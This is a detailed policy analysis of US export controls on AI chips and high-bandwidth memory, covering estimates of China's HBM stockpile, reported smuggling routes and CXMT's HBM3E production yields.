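In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept one part that matters for memory, which applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to goods going anywhere in the world.

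The November rule is mainly meant to limit Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't apply to HBM sold on its own, or to systems that only recommend products or posts.

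The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 ran on roughly 1,800 chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the rule would cover a foreign data centre less than half that size. Renting chips abroad was one way for Chinese companies to run large models without any HBM in China, and the bureau has made this harder. Like the limits on processors, the threshold depends only on arithmetic, so a data centre full of chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory could serve far more long conversations before reaching it.

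A temporary general licence for HBM is due to expire on 31 December 2026. It lets companies from outside China send HBM into the country for manufacturing if the AI hardware containing it will be used elsewhere by non-Chinese companies. HBM that ends up in ordinary consumer electronics can go to any country. The November rule did not amend the part of the regulations that contains this licence, so it did not extend the deadline.

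Covington also found an apparent mistake in the general licence. Its text waives a licence requirement that doesn't apply to HBM, rather than the one that does. Foreign manufacturers with plants in China may need individual licences when the general licence expires. This should have little effect on Chinese inference, because the general licence never allowed Chinese companies to put foreign HBM in their own AI accelerators.

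The Affiliates Rule matters more for equipment. The bureau published it in September 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Without it, a listed company can sometimes buy restricted goods through a subsidiary with a different name. The bureau suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects this extension to the truce between the two countries. If the rule returns, it will affect subsidiaries of companies such as Huawei, but not those of CXMT unless the bureau also puts CXMT on the list.

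### CXMT and the dispute over tighter controls

The bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List when it issued the December 2024 rules. CXMT was not among them, although it is the Chinese company most likely to replace imported HBM with its own. Grunewald and Akula attribute the omission to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. In May 2025, there were reports that the bureau was considering adding CXMT, but Grunewald and Akula think the administration shelved the idea for the sake of the trade talks.

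CXMT does appear on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, but that listing is much narrower and, according to Grunewald and Akula, only stops the US military from doing business with the company. The Pentagon confirmed the designation in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Chip manufacturer CXMT asks Pentagon to remove it from list* (2026), and CXMT sued to overturn it. Wang (2026), in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, connects the lawsuit to CXMT's hopes of selling more memory abroad during a global shortage.

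Pressure in Congress has grown since then. On 12 November 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and cut it off from US technology (Reuters, *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*, 2026). His request suggests that CXMT was not already on the Entity List. The same day, Shepardson reported that a growing number of lawmakers were criticising the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a key trade blacklist (*Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, 2026).

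Adding CXMT to the Entity List would extend US licensing from the facilities that make advanced DRAM to the whole company. US suppliers would then need a license even to sell machines to a CXMT factory for older DRAM, since the machines could be moved from there to advanced production. With a Footnote 5 designation, the restriction would also apply to equipment from countries without an exemption, such as South Korea.

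The proposal would not stop Tokyo Electron from selling to CXMT from Japan, which is a serious weakness. Grunewald and Akula recognise this, and point out that Japanese law doesn't give the government the same broad power to restrict exports to particular companies. They want the United States to persuade Japan to change its law or help Tokyo Electron find other customers. As a last resort, they would have the bureau withdraw Japan's exemption.

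Grunewald and Akula raise similar concerns about lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older immersion lithography machines. A factory can expose each layer several times to make finer patterns than these machines were designed for, though this is slower and causes more defects. Grunewald and Akula propose that the Netherlands ban servicing of the machines that ASML, the largest maker of lithography equipment, has already sold to China. This could work faster than a ban on new sales because the machines need regular maintenance.

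The rules also don't cover machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly and makes the stack thinner. Grunewald and Akula expect the technique to be critical for future generations of HBM. They want controls on these machines, and on machines that check the alignment of layers or cut dies from wafers with plasma. CXMT is still working on much older types of HBM, so these controls would matter mainly in later years.

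Grunewald and Akula's remaining complaints are about timing and enforcement. The US government signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming and then gave sellers another month to comply, which left plenty of time for stockpiling. They want future rules to take effect with almost no notice, even if some allies object. They also support a 60% increase in the bureau's budget, to $303 million, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would use money from penalties to reward people who report smuggling.

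There are reasonable arguments against stricter US rules. Tokyo Electron would lose a large part of its income, and allied governments may cooperate less if Washington overrides their export laws. Washington granted the exemptions partly to secure that cooperation. The bureau also found that Chinese companies had continued to buy equipment made outside the United States after earlier controls took effect. Unless other countries join in, a stricter US rule may mostly move sales from American toolmakers to foreign ones.

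Sceptics also argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this some support, describing how China responded to earlier restrictions by paying for research, building up alternative suppliers and funding its own makers of chip equipment. But it also notes that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so the controls can't be the only cause. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy domestic tools they would otherwise have avoided.

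The Trump administration's decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 rests partly on the idea that Chinese companies with access to good American chips won't want Huawei's. Grunewald and Akula reply that this works only if Huawei's chips remain worse, and that HBM controls help keep them worse. This is a good answer if the goal is to hold back Huawei, but H200 sales and HBM controls work against each other if the goal is to limit how much inference China can run, because every H200 contains HBM.

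A ban on CXMT's products in the US market, which Cotton also wants, has a weaker connection to HBM. CXMT earns its money from ordinary DRAM, so losing American customers could leave it with less to invest. But the ban would also leave American buyers with fewer suppliers during a memory shortage, and CXMT could probably sell the same chips elsewhere.

Tighter equipment controls would take time to affect Chinese inference. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. A new restriction on machines would therefore have little effect on how many stacks CXMT makes next year, unless it also covered spare parts and servicing for CXMT's existing machines.

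## Records of stockpiled and diverted Samsung and SK Hynix memory

How long Chinese companies can keep building accelerators without new foreign HBM depends on how much they bought before the ban. The usual estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is 13 million stacks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) published the figure in April 2025, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) broke it down that September. According to the second report, Samsung had sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US rule and the compliance deadline. The other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

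### Where the 13 million comes from

Neither article cites customs records, invoices or named sources for these numbers. The September article also describes the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, although HBM2E is well above the legal threshold.

Other researchers use the same total, but they probably didn't reach it independently. Grunewald and Akula also give 13 million stacks and, like SemiAnalysis, estimate that these could supply 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. They divide the stacks differently, with Samsung sending 6 million to Huawei and Baidu before the announcement and 7 million following in the last month. That would make Samsung the source of all 13 million. Epoch AI writes in one footnote that Huawei itself stockpiled 13 million stacks, but assumes in another that Huawei got 80% of them.

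The evidence that Chinese companies bought heavily is stronger than the evidence for how much they bought. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* relayed foreign press reports in August 2024, four months before the rule. A source said the companies had started buying early that year and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later reported that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production.

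Seven million stacks is a lot to ship in a month, and Samsung must have begun making most of them well before December, since Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. This is plausible because the US government had signalled the controls for months and Samsung had spare HBM. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, Samsung had won little business from Western accelerator companies and sold to Chinese customers instead.

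The total of about 13 million stacks is also roughly what Huawei would have needed for its supply of logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The 910B, an older chip, needs four 16 GB stacks and the 910C needs eight, so these chips would need 11.6 million stacks, or 14.5 million if a fifth of them failed in packaging. But both estimates come from the same firm, so the match is only modest support for the total.

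Samsung said in 2023 that it had not traded with Huawei since the US sanctions of 2020, but added that it was difficult to control the whole supply chain (Daum's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei*). SK Hynix also says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). These denials are consistent with the stockpile estimate, because Samsung could sell HBM to many other Chinese companies until the December rule took effect, and SemiAnalysis believes Samsung's customers passed the stacks on to Huawei.

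China's government hasn't confirmed any of these accounts of the stockpile's size, but its requests in trade talks suggest that it expected a shortage. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report that during talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### What the teardowns found

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian company that takes chips apart to identify their components, announced in August 2025 that it had obtained and analysed a 910C. By October, it had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, and the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in two different samples, according to a longer extract from the same story in the forum post *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

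This is strong evidence that Huawei put foreign HBM in its main chip of 2025. It also confirms the type of memory, which affects what Huawei can do with the rest of its stock. But a few samples can't show how many of the several hundred thousand 910Cs contain foreign memory, let alone how many stacks were still in a warehouse.

The teardowns don't show when the memory was bought either. HBM2E was already on sale before the 2020 sanctions, so the SK Hynix parts could be old stock that Huawei bought directly. They could also have come through another buyer years later. Both could have happened without anyone breaking the December 2024 rule.

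### How much Huawei had left

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026 by subtracting the memory that Huawei had already used:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It made about 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025. These contain 1.2 million stacks. If only 80% of chips survive packaging, making them used up 1.5 million.
3. It made about 610,000 910Cs, which contain 4.9 million stacks and used up 6.1 million.
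4. This leaves 2.8 million stacks. At eight per chip and the same 80% packaging yield, they are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The whole calculation fits in one formula:

910Cs still to come = (S × h × y − 6.08 million) / 8

S is the number of stacks China bought, h is Huawei's share of them, and y is the packaging yield. At most S × h × y stacks can end up in working Huawei chips, and 6.08 million are already in them.

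With Epoch AI's assumptions, the product is 8.32 million. The answer is the fairly small difference between this and 6.08 million, so small errors in the inputs have large effects. If the stockpile was 10% smaller, for example, the number of remaining 910Cs would fall by 37%. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | 910Cs Huawei could still build |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumptions | 280,000 |
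| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 410,000 |
| 75% of chips survive packaging | 215,000 |
| 90% of chips survive packaging | 410,000 |
| China bought 10 million stacks | 40,000 |
| China bought 11.4 million stacks | 150,000 |
| China bought 15 million stacks | 440,000 |
| The 13 million include the memory in all of Huawei's 2024 chips | 60,000 |

If China bought fewer than 9.5 million stacks, Huawei would have had none left by the start of 2026. More than one assumption could also be wrong. Huawei could build only about 90,000 more 910Cs with a 70% share and a 75% packaging yield, and about 560,000 if both were 90%.

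Huawei's share is the hardest of these inputs to check. Epoch AI also uses 80% for smuggled memory, where it explains the figure as Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production. Huawei's share of purchases may have been different, since Baidu and various startups were also stockpiling. Any memory Huawei didn't get is still in China, though, and could go into other companies' accelerators. At an 80% share for Huawei, that remainder is 2.6 million stacks.

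The packaging yield figure has some outside support. TrendForce reports an estimate from CSIS's industry sources that about 75% of 910Cs "have completed" advanced packaging, which probably means they survived it. Epoch AI's calculation treats every stack in a failed package as lost. If Huawei could salvage all of those stacks, the result would rise to 540,000, but removing stacks often damages them, so Huawei probably can't recover them all.

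The last row of the table concerns what the 13 million stacks include. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues write that China "procured" them, which could mean everything it ever bought, including memory that Huawei had used before the ban. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If all of these chips used memory from the 13 million stacks, and all those that weren't 910Cs were 910Bs, Huawei would have had memory for only about 60,000 more 910Cs.

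This reading would help explain why SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI has Huawei using the last of its stock during 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.6 million 910Cs is 13 million HBM stacks divided by eight per chip, with no allowance for packaging losses or 910Bs. Taken at face value, it would leave plenty of memory after 2025. The earlier date makes more sense after subtracting packaging losses and the chips made in 2024.

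A reasonable central estimate is 280,000, but anything from almost none to about half a million is plausible. Even the high end is less than Huawei's total Ascend output in 2025, so the stockpile could delay a shortage by months rather than years.

### Why the old memory doesn't suit the 950DT

Huawei can't simply put the remaining HBM2E in its new decode chip, the 950DT. The chip has room for four stacks, half as many as the 910C, so its 96 GB version needs 24 GB and about 1 TB/s from each stack. Most of the stockpile consists of 16 GB stacks with eight dies, and HBM2E delivers at most 0.46 TB/s per stack. Four of these stacks would give the chip 64 GB and 1.8 TB/s, two-thirds of the intended capacity and less than half the intended bandwidth.

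Epoch AI concludes that the 950DT needs "HBM3-class memory or better". Standard HBM3 delivers 0.82 TB/s per stack, or 3.3 TB/s from four stacks, so reaching the full 4 TB/s would take either an unusually fast version of HBM3 or the newer HBM3E.

The stockpile is therefore useful mainly for making more 910Cs. The 910C is still a good chip for inference, with 80% of the 950DT's bandwidth and more memory than the 950DT's 96 GB version. But it uses twice as many stacks, and Huawei can't mass-produce its newer design with the memory it bought in 2024. For that, it needs Chinese HBM or stacks smuggled in since the ban.

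### Memory shipped after the ban

Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged in April 2025 that companies were still sending HBM to China by using the exemption for memory packaged with a processor. They said that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, sold HBM2E to the chip design company Faraday, which had it loosely attached to cheap logic dies and shipped to China, where buyers could remove the memory. They described the shipments as technically legal.

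Their main public evidence was that CoAsia's revenue had risen steeply since the start of 2025, just after the controls took effect. By September, SemiAnalysis believed this flow had stopped, because CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal, but thought there could be others. The timing is suspicious, but total revenue doesn't show what CoAsia sold, who received it or whether anyone later removed the memory. Grunewald and Akula recommend that the US government investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the rules.

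Epoch AI uses the same kind of evidence to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It takes the two companies' revenue above a baseline, assumes that all of the excess came from smuggled HBM, and divides by $15 per gigabyte. It then assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. In its model, the memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs and saved enough of the stockpile for about 150,000 more in 2026, which raises the 2026 estimate from 280,000 to 430,000. The model also adds 80,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs from memory smuggled in 2026.

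Working backwards with an 80% packaging yield, these figures imply about $450 million of excess revenue for 2025 and $180 million for 2026. Each step from revenue to chips could be badly wrong:

- Memory prices rose sharply. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimated 50% increase in DRAM costs in the last quarter of 2025 alone. A memory distributor's revenue would have risen even if it had sold the same amount to the same customers.
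- If CoAsia sold the memory to Faraday and Faraday sold it on, adding up both companies' excess revenue would count the same stacks twice.
- Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but SemiAnalysis identified CoAsia's shipments as HBM2E. If the 2026 flow was also HBM2E, it could not supply any 950DTs, though it would be enough for about 60,000 910Cs.
- Some stacks break during removal, and a packaging yield doesn't include that loss.

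Most of these problems would make the estimate too high, but it also omits any smuggling that didn't pass through these two companies. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. That seems right, and there is very little evidence for the figure of 80,000 950DTs in particular.

The most recent account of smuggling is The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, from November 2026. It describes the same basic method, with Samsung and SK Hynix memory attached to processors too weak to be useful in a data centre. According to Stan's summary, the reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. They also reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to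 find the memory themselves.

Both Korean companies told The Information that they comply with export rules. The Information said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* criticised the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. This is a fair objection to using the report to estimate quantities, but a weaker reason to doubt that smuggling happens, since SemiAnalysis described nearly the same method a year and a half earlier.

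If Huawei really is asking customers to bring their own HBM, it must have too little of the kind its new chips need. But it could still have HBM2E from the 2024 stockpile left for 910Cs, since the 960DT will presumably need newer memory.

### Prosecutions

Court cases could provide firmer numbers, because prosecutors have to document what a defendant shipped. So far, the main US cases involve complete Nvidia chips and servers rather than separate HBM. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors allege that defendants used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. On 1 October 2026, US authorities said they had arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley and charged him with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million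 (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The case against him still has to be proved.

Smuggled servers bring HBM into China already attached to good processors, but the amounts in a single case are small compared with the stockpile. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000. At that price, the entire $300 million would have bought 7,500 chips, with 60,000 HBM stacks. That is less than half a percent of the 13 million stacks in the stockpile, although the B300's stacks are much faster and larger than HBM2E.

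The lack of a prominent HBM case is weak evidence that little HBM gets through. Grunewald and Akula describe the bureau that enforces the controls as very short of resources, and a small memory stack is easier to hide than a server. If the shipments SemiAnalysis described were technically legal, there may also have been no crime to prosecute.

### What smuggled memory costs

A chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a single HBM3E unit sold for several hundred dollars in China a year ago and now costs about $4,000. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the $4,000 figure comes from one broker.

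At the Shenzhen price of $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 GB, memory costs about $110 to $170 per gigabyte, or 7 to 11 times the $15 that Epoch AI used to convert revenue into memory. Epoch AI's estimate of excess revenue, which it converted into enough smuggled memory for 80,000 950DTs, would pay for only about 7,000 to 11,000 at that price. The true number could be well above that, because smugglers and brokers take a share and the distributors probably received much less than the final buyer paid. Without knowing the price, the revenue method can establish little about the quantity of memory sold.

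The price is more useful as a sign of how scarce the memory is. At $4,000 a stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, and Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for around $20,000. Huawei would struggle to profit from chips built with memory bought at that price. If smugglers were bringing in enough HBM to meet demand, competition between them should have kept the price much closer to what buyers pay elsewhere. But part of the increase must come from the worldwide memory shortage, and the price could also be high because smuggling has become riskier.

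## Reports from CXMT and other Chinese memory makers

Chinese chip designers need a domestic supplier of HBM because the stockpile is shrinking and smuggled stacks sell for thousands of dollars. CXMT is the closest to becoming one. According to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026), Morgan Stanley analysts wrote on 5 December 2026 that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%. Two days earlier, analysts at the Japanese broker Nomura had put the yield at only about 25% after final testing.

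From the same number of wafers, a 40% yield gives 1.6 times as many stacks as a 25% yield. CXMT hasn't confirmed either figure. Zakaria (2025) notes in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that the company rarely makes public statements, and it didn't respond when Reuters asked about its HBM in October. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, analysts' private enquiries and CXMT's filings for its stock-market listing.

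### How a factory makes a stack

Making HBM takes all the steps of making ordinary DRAM and several more:

1. The factory builds memory cells on a silicon wafer. Each cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which sits in a hole 40 to 60 times as deep as it is wide.
2. It etches holes for the vertical connections and fills them with metal. They are 3 to 5 micrometres across and less than 100 micrometres deep.
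3. It tests the dies on the wafer and marks the ones that don't work.
4. It thins the wafer from the back and cuts it into separate dies.
5. A machine stacks 8 or 12 working dies on a base die and bonds them together.
6. The factory tests the finished stack.
7. A packaging company mounts several stacks beside a processor.

The industry calls the work on the wafer the front end and the stacking the back end. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM even at the front end, because the dies are larger and the cells have to perform better.

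Companies bond the dies in two main ways. Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies and join them one at a time with heat and pressure. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which is faster and carries heat away better. Heat matters because, according to Zakaria, HBM failures are the most common cause of AI chip failures. However, thin dies are more likely to warp with SK Hynix's method.

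Zakaria cites reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method for HBM3 and later generations, but Wang, Xie and Patel consider this unsettled in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (SemiAnalysis, 2026). If CXMT is using this method, it needs a good moulding compound. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with its Japanese supplier, Namics, and the two developed their compound together over years. Some Chinese sources name the domestic company Huahai Chengke as CXMT's supplier. Zakaria couldn't confirm this and expects any such partnership to take years to reach a high yield.

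### How losses compound

Suppose each layer has a probability p of surviving the stacking process, and one bad layer ruins the whole stack. The share of stacks with n layers that work is then

stacking yield = pⁿ

This is a simplification, since memory makers can build in spare connections to replace a few broken ones. But it shows why taller stacks are so much harder to make:

| Success rate per layer | Working 8-high stacks | Working 12-high stacks |
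|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

The overall yield also depends on how many DRAM dies worked in the first place:

overall yield = front-end yield × back-end yield

Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that CXMT's front-end yield for 8-high HBM3 was about 35% and its back-end yield about 70%, for an overall yield of about 25%. At those rates, 350 of every 1,000 dies would work. They would make 43 stacks, of which about 30 would pass the final test. With perfect yields, the same dies would make 125 stacks.

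At these yields, CXMT must test dies before stacking them. If it stacked eight untested dies, the chance that all of them were good would be 0.35⁸, or about 1 in 4,400.

A back-end yield of 70% for eight layers implies a success rate of 95.6% per layer. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would work. The 350 good dies would make 29 12-high stacks, of which 17 would work.

With four stacks of HBM3E, Huawei's 950DT would need 8-high stacks for its 96 GB version and 12-high stacks for its 144 GB version. At the yields above, 1,000 memory dies would supply about seven of the 96 GB version or four of the 144 GB version. In the earlier example with LLaMA-3 70B and long conversations, the smaller memory reduced a server's output by only 8%. If memory is scarcer than logic dies, Huawei could therefore generate about 1.6 times as many tokens by using 8-high stacks. That would be a good reason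 to sell a 96 GB version, though Huawei hasn't given its reasons.

By Wang and colleagues' figures, CXMT loses more yield at the front end than in stacking, although they describe stacking as the company's main obstacle in HBM. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only from 25% to 35%. Raising the front-end yield to 85%, the low end of what they consider normal for mature DRAM of this generation, would raise the overall yield to 60%. Stacking could still be the harder problem to solve, especially with 12 layers.

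### From HBM2 to HBM3E

CXMT began in 2016 in Hefei, whose city government paid about 80% of the cost of the project's first phase. It licensed DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from Qimonda and other foreign companies. Wang and colleagues credit these engineers, more than the patents, with CXMT's later progress, including its work on HBM.

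In late 2025, Zakaria put CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind the three leading companies. Some experts cited in that analysis expected its HBM3 yield to stay below 40% until the second half of 2026. In June 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, CXMT was still struggling to produce a stable supply of 8-high HBM3 and had even more trouble with 12-high stacks. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for the accelerators they would sell in 2027.

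CXMT had been working on HBM3E since at least 2024, according to Reuters. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making the memory in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, which means manufacturing a product before testing is complete and accepting that some of it may be unusable. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, were already evaluating the memory and could start using it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well.

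Reuters gave a more detailed account on 28 October, based on two people familiar with the matter. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Its yield was about 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT was going ahead anyway because its customers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere. One of the people expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products.

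The August and October reports seem to conflict, since the first said CXMT had started production and the second said it was about to. Most likely, CXMT was making trial batches in August and planning regular production for the end of the year. Morgan Stanley's November date for mass production fits that schedule, although the terms "limited" and "mass" production don't specify how many wafers CXMT was using.

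CXMT's HBM3E may also be slower than SK Hynix's. One of Reuters's sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. With four stacks at standard HBM3 speed, a 950DT would have 18% less bandwidth than Huawei announced, and its output would fall by the same proportion when memory bandwidth is the limit. That loss is fairly small compared with having no HBM at all, so the number of stacks CXMT makes matters much more to how much inference China can run than whether each stack matches SK Hynix's.

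The other source told Reuters that customers had received two versions, a standard design and an updated one meant to improve yields. CXMT was therefore still revising the design shortly before production began.

### Which yield to believe

| Source | Date | Memory | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | 8-high HBM3 | About 25% |
| Reuters | October 2026 | HBM3E | 20% to 30% |
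| Nomura, in 林 | December 2026 | HBM | About 25% after final testing |
| Morgan Stanley, in 林 | December 2026 | HBM3E | About 40% |

Three of the four estimates are close to 25%. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 40% for November could still be right, because yields often rise quickly when a factory starts regular production. The banks may also have measured different things. For example, if 40% of DRAM dies passed the wafer test and 62% of stacks then worked, the yield after final testing would be 25%. Nobody has published enough detail to check this. A yield between 25% and 40% seems the most reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, with slightly better support for the lower figure.

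Even a 25% yield may not be a bad start. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began mass production of HBM3E in 2024. Neither company publishes its HBM3E yields (장, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, 2026), so both sides of the comparison are uncertain.

CXMT is aiming for a yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to Morgan Stanley. This looks ambitious. If its back-end yield stayed at 70%, its front-end yield would have to reach 71%, twice the June estimate, to achieve even the low end of that range. The Korean companies seem to have needed about two years to get from their starting yields to about 70%, and they had better equipment.

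Samsung has moved on to HBM4E, which is two generations newer than the memory CXMT has just started making. Samsung's chief technology officer told staff in June that more than 70% of its HBM4E was passing reliability tests, according to 许, in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*. The industry usually considers a process mature at 80%. The share of chips that pass reliability tests isn't directly comparable with CXMT's production yield.

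### The listing and CXMT's spending plans

CXMT's stock-market listing in July 2026 produced the best public information about its finances. The company initially sought to raise RMB 29.5 billion ($4.3 billion), according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. It planned to spend RMB 20.5 billion of this on upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology, and RMB 9 billion on research.

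Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project and doesn't mention HBM at all. But Yicai cites "the prospectus and industry analysis" when it says that foreign memory makers had moved capacity to HBM and server DRAM, so the prospectus may mention HBM in describing the market. Either way, CXMT didn't promise investors that it would spend a particular sum on HBM.

Counterpoint Research (2026) instead says the proceeds would go to the next DRAM generation, HBM3 development and new factories, but it doesn't cite a passage in the prospectus for this. The accounts may differ because CXMT raised RMB 57.9 billion, almost twice what the original plan covered, which leaves plenty of money for HBM. If CXMT hopes to keep buying American equipment, it also has an obvious reason not to advertise HBM, which the US government is trying to keep out of China.

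Ordinary DRAM brings in nearly all of CXMT's revenue. In 2025, LPDDR accounted for 66% and DDR for 32%. HBM and everything else made up the remaining 2%, or about $170 million of the company's $8.6 billion.

Wang and colleagues estimate how many wafers CXMT can process each month and how many of them it uses for HBM:

| End of year | All DRAM, wafers per month | HBM, wafers per month | Share used for HBM |
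|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Nomura also expects a total of 350,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, and Counterpoint Research expects 420,000 in 2027. Nomura reports a target of about 600,000 for 2030.

The HBM column is much less certain. Wang and colleagues built it partly on the assumption that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would. CXMT also has to stack the memory dies it makes. The opening of its new RMB 17.1 billion HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of that year. Until then, CXMT presumably relies on its existing lines and partners.

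### Why ordinary DRAM gets most of the wafers

A worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's average selling price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026, after increases of more than 60% in each of the previous two quarters. Its DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals' DDR5, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it still earned a gross margin of more than 70%.

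A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT would therefore have to charge more than three times as much per gigabyte for HBM to earn the same revenue per wafer, and it would also have to pay for the stacking. In June, Wang and colleagues concluded that putting ordinary DRAM first made business sense for CXMT.

This argument may have weakened since then. Chinese buyers now reportedly pay several times the normal price for smuggled HBM, and they might pay CXMT enough to make HBM more profitable than ordinary DRAM. But Morgan Stanley expects the DRAM shortage to continue, with global supply about 17% below demand in 2026 and 15% below in 2027. That would probably keep ordinary DRAM very profitable throughout the period when China most needs HBM.

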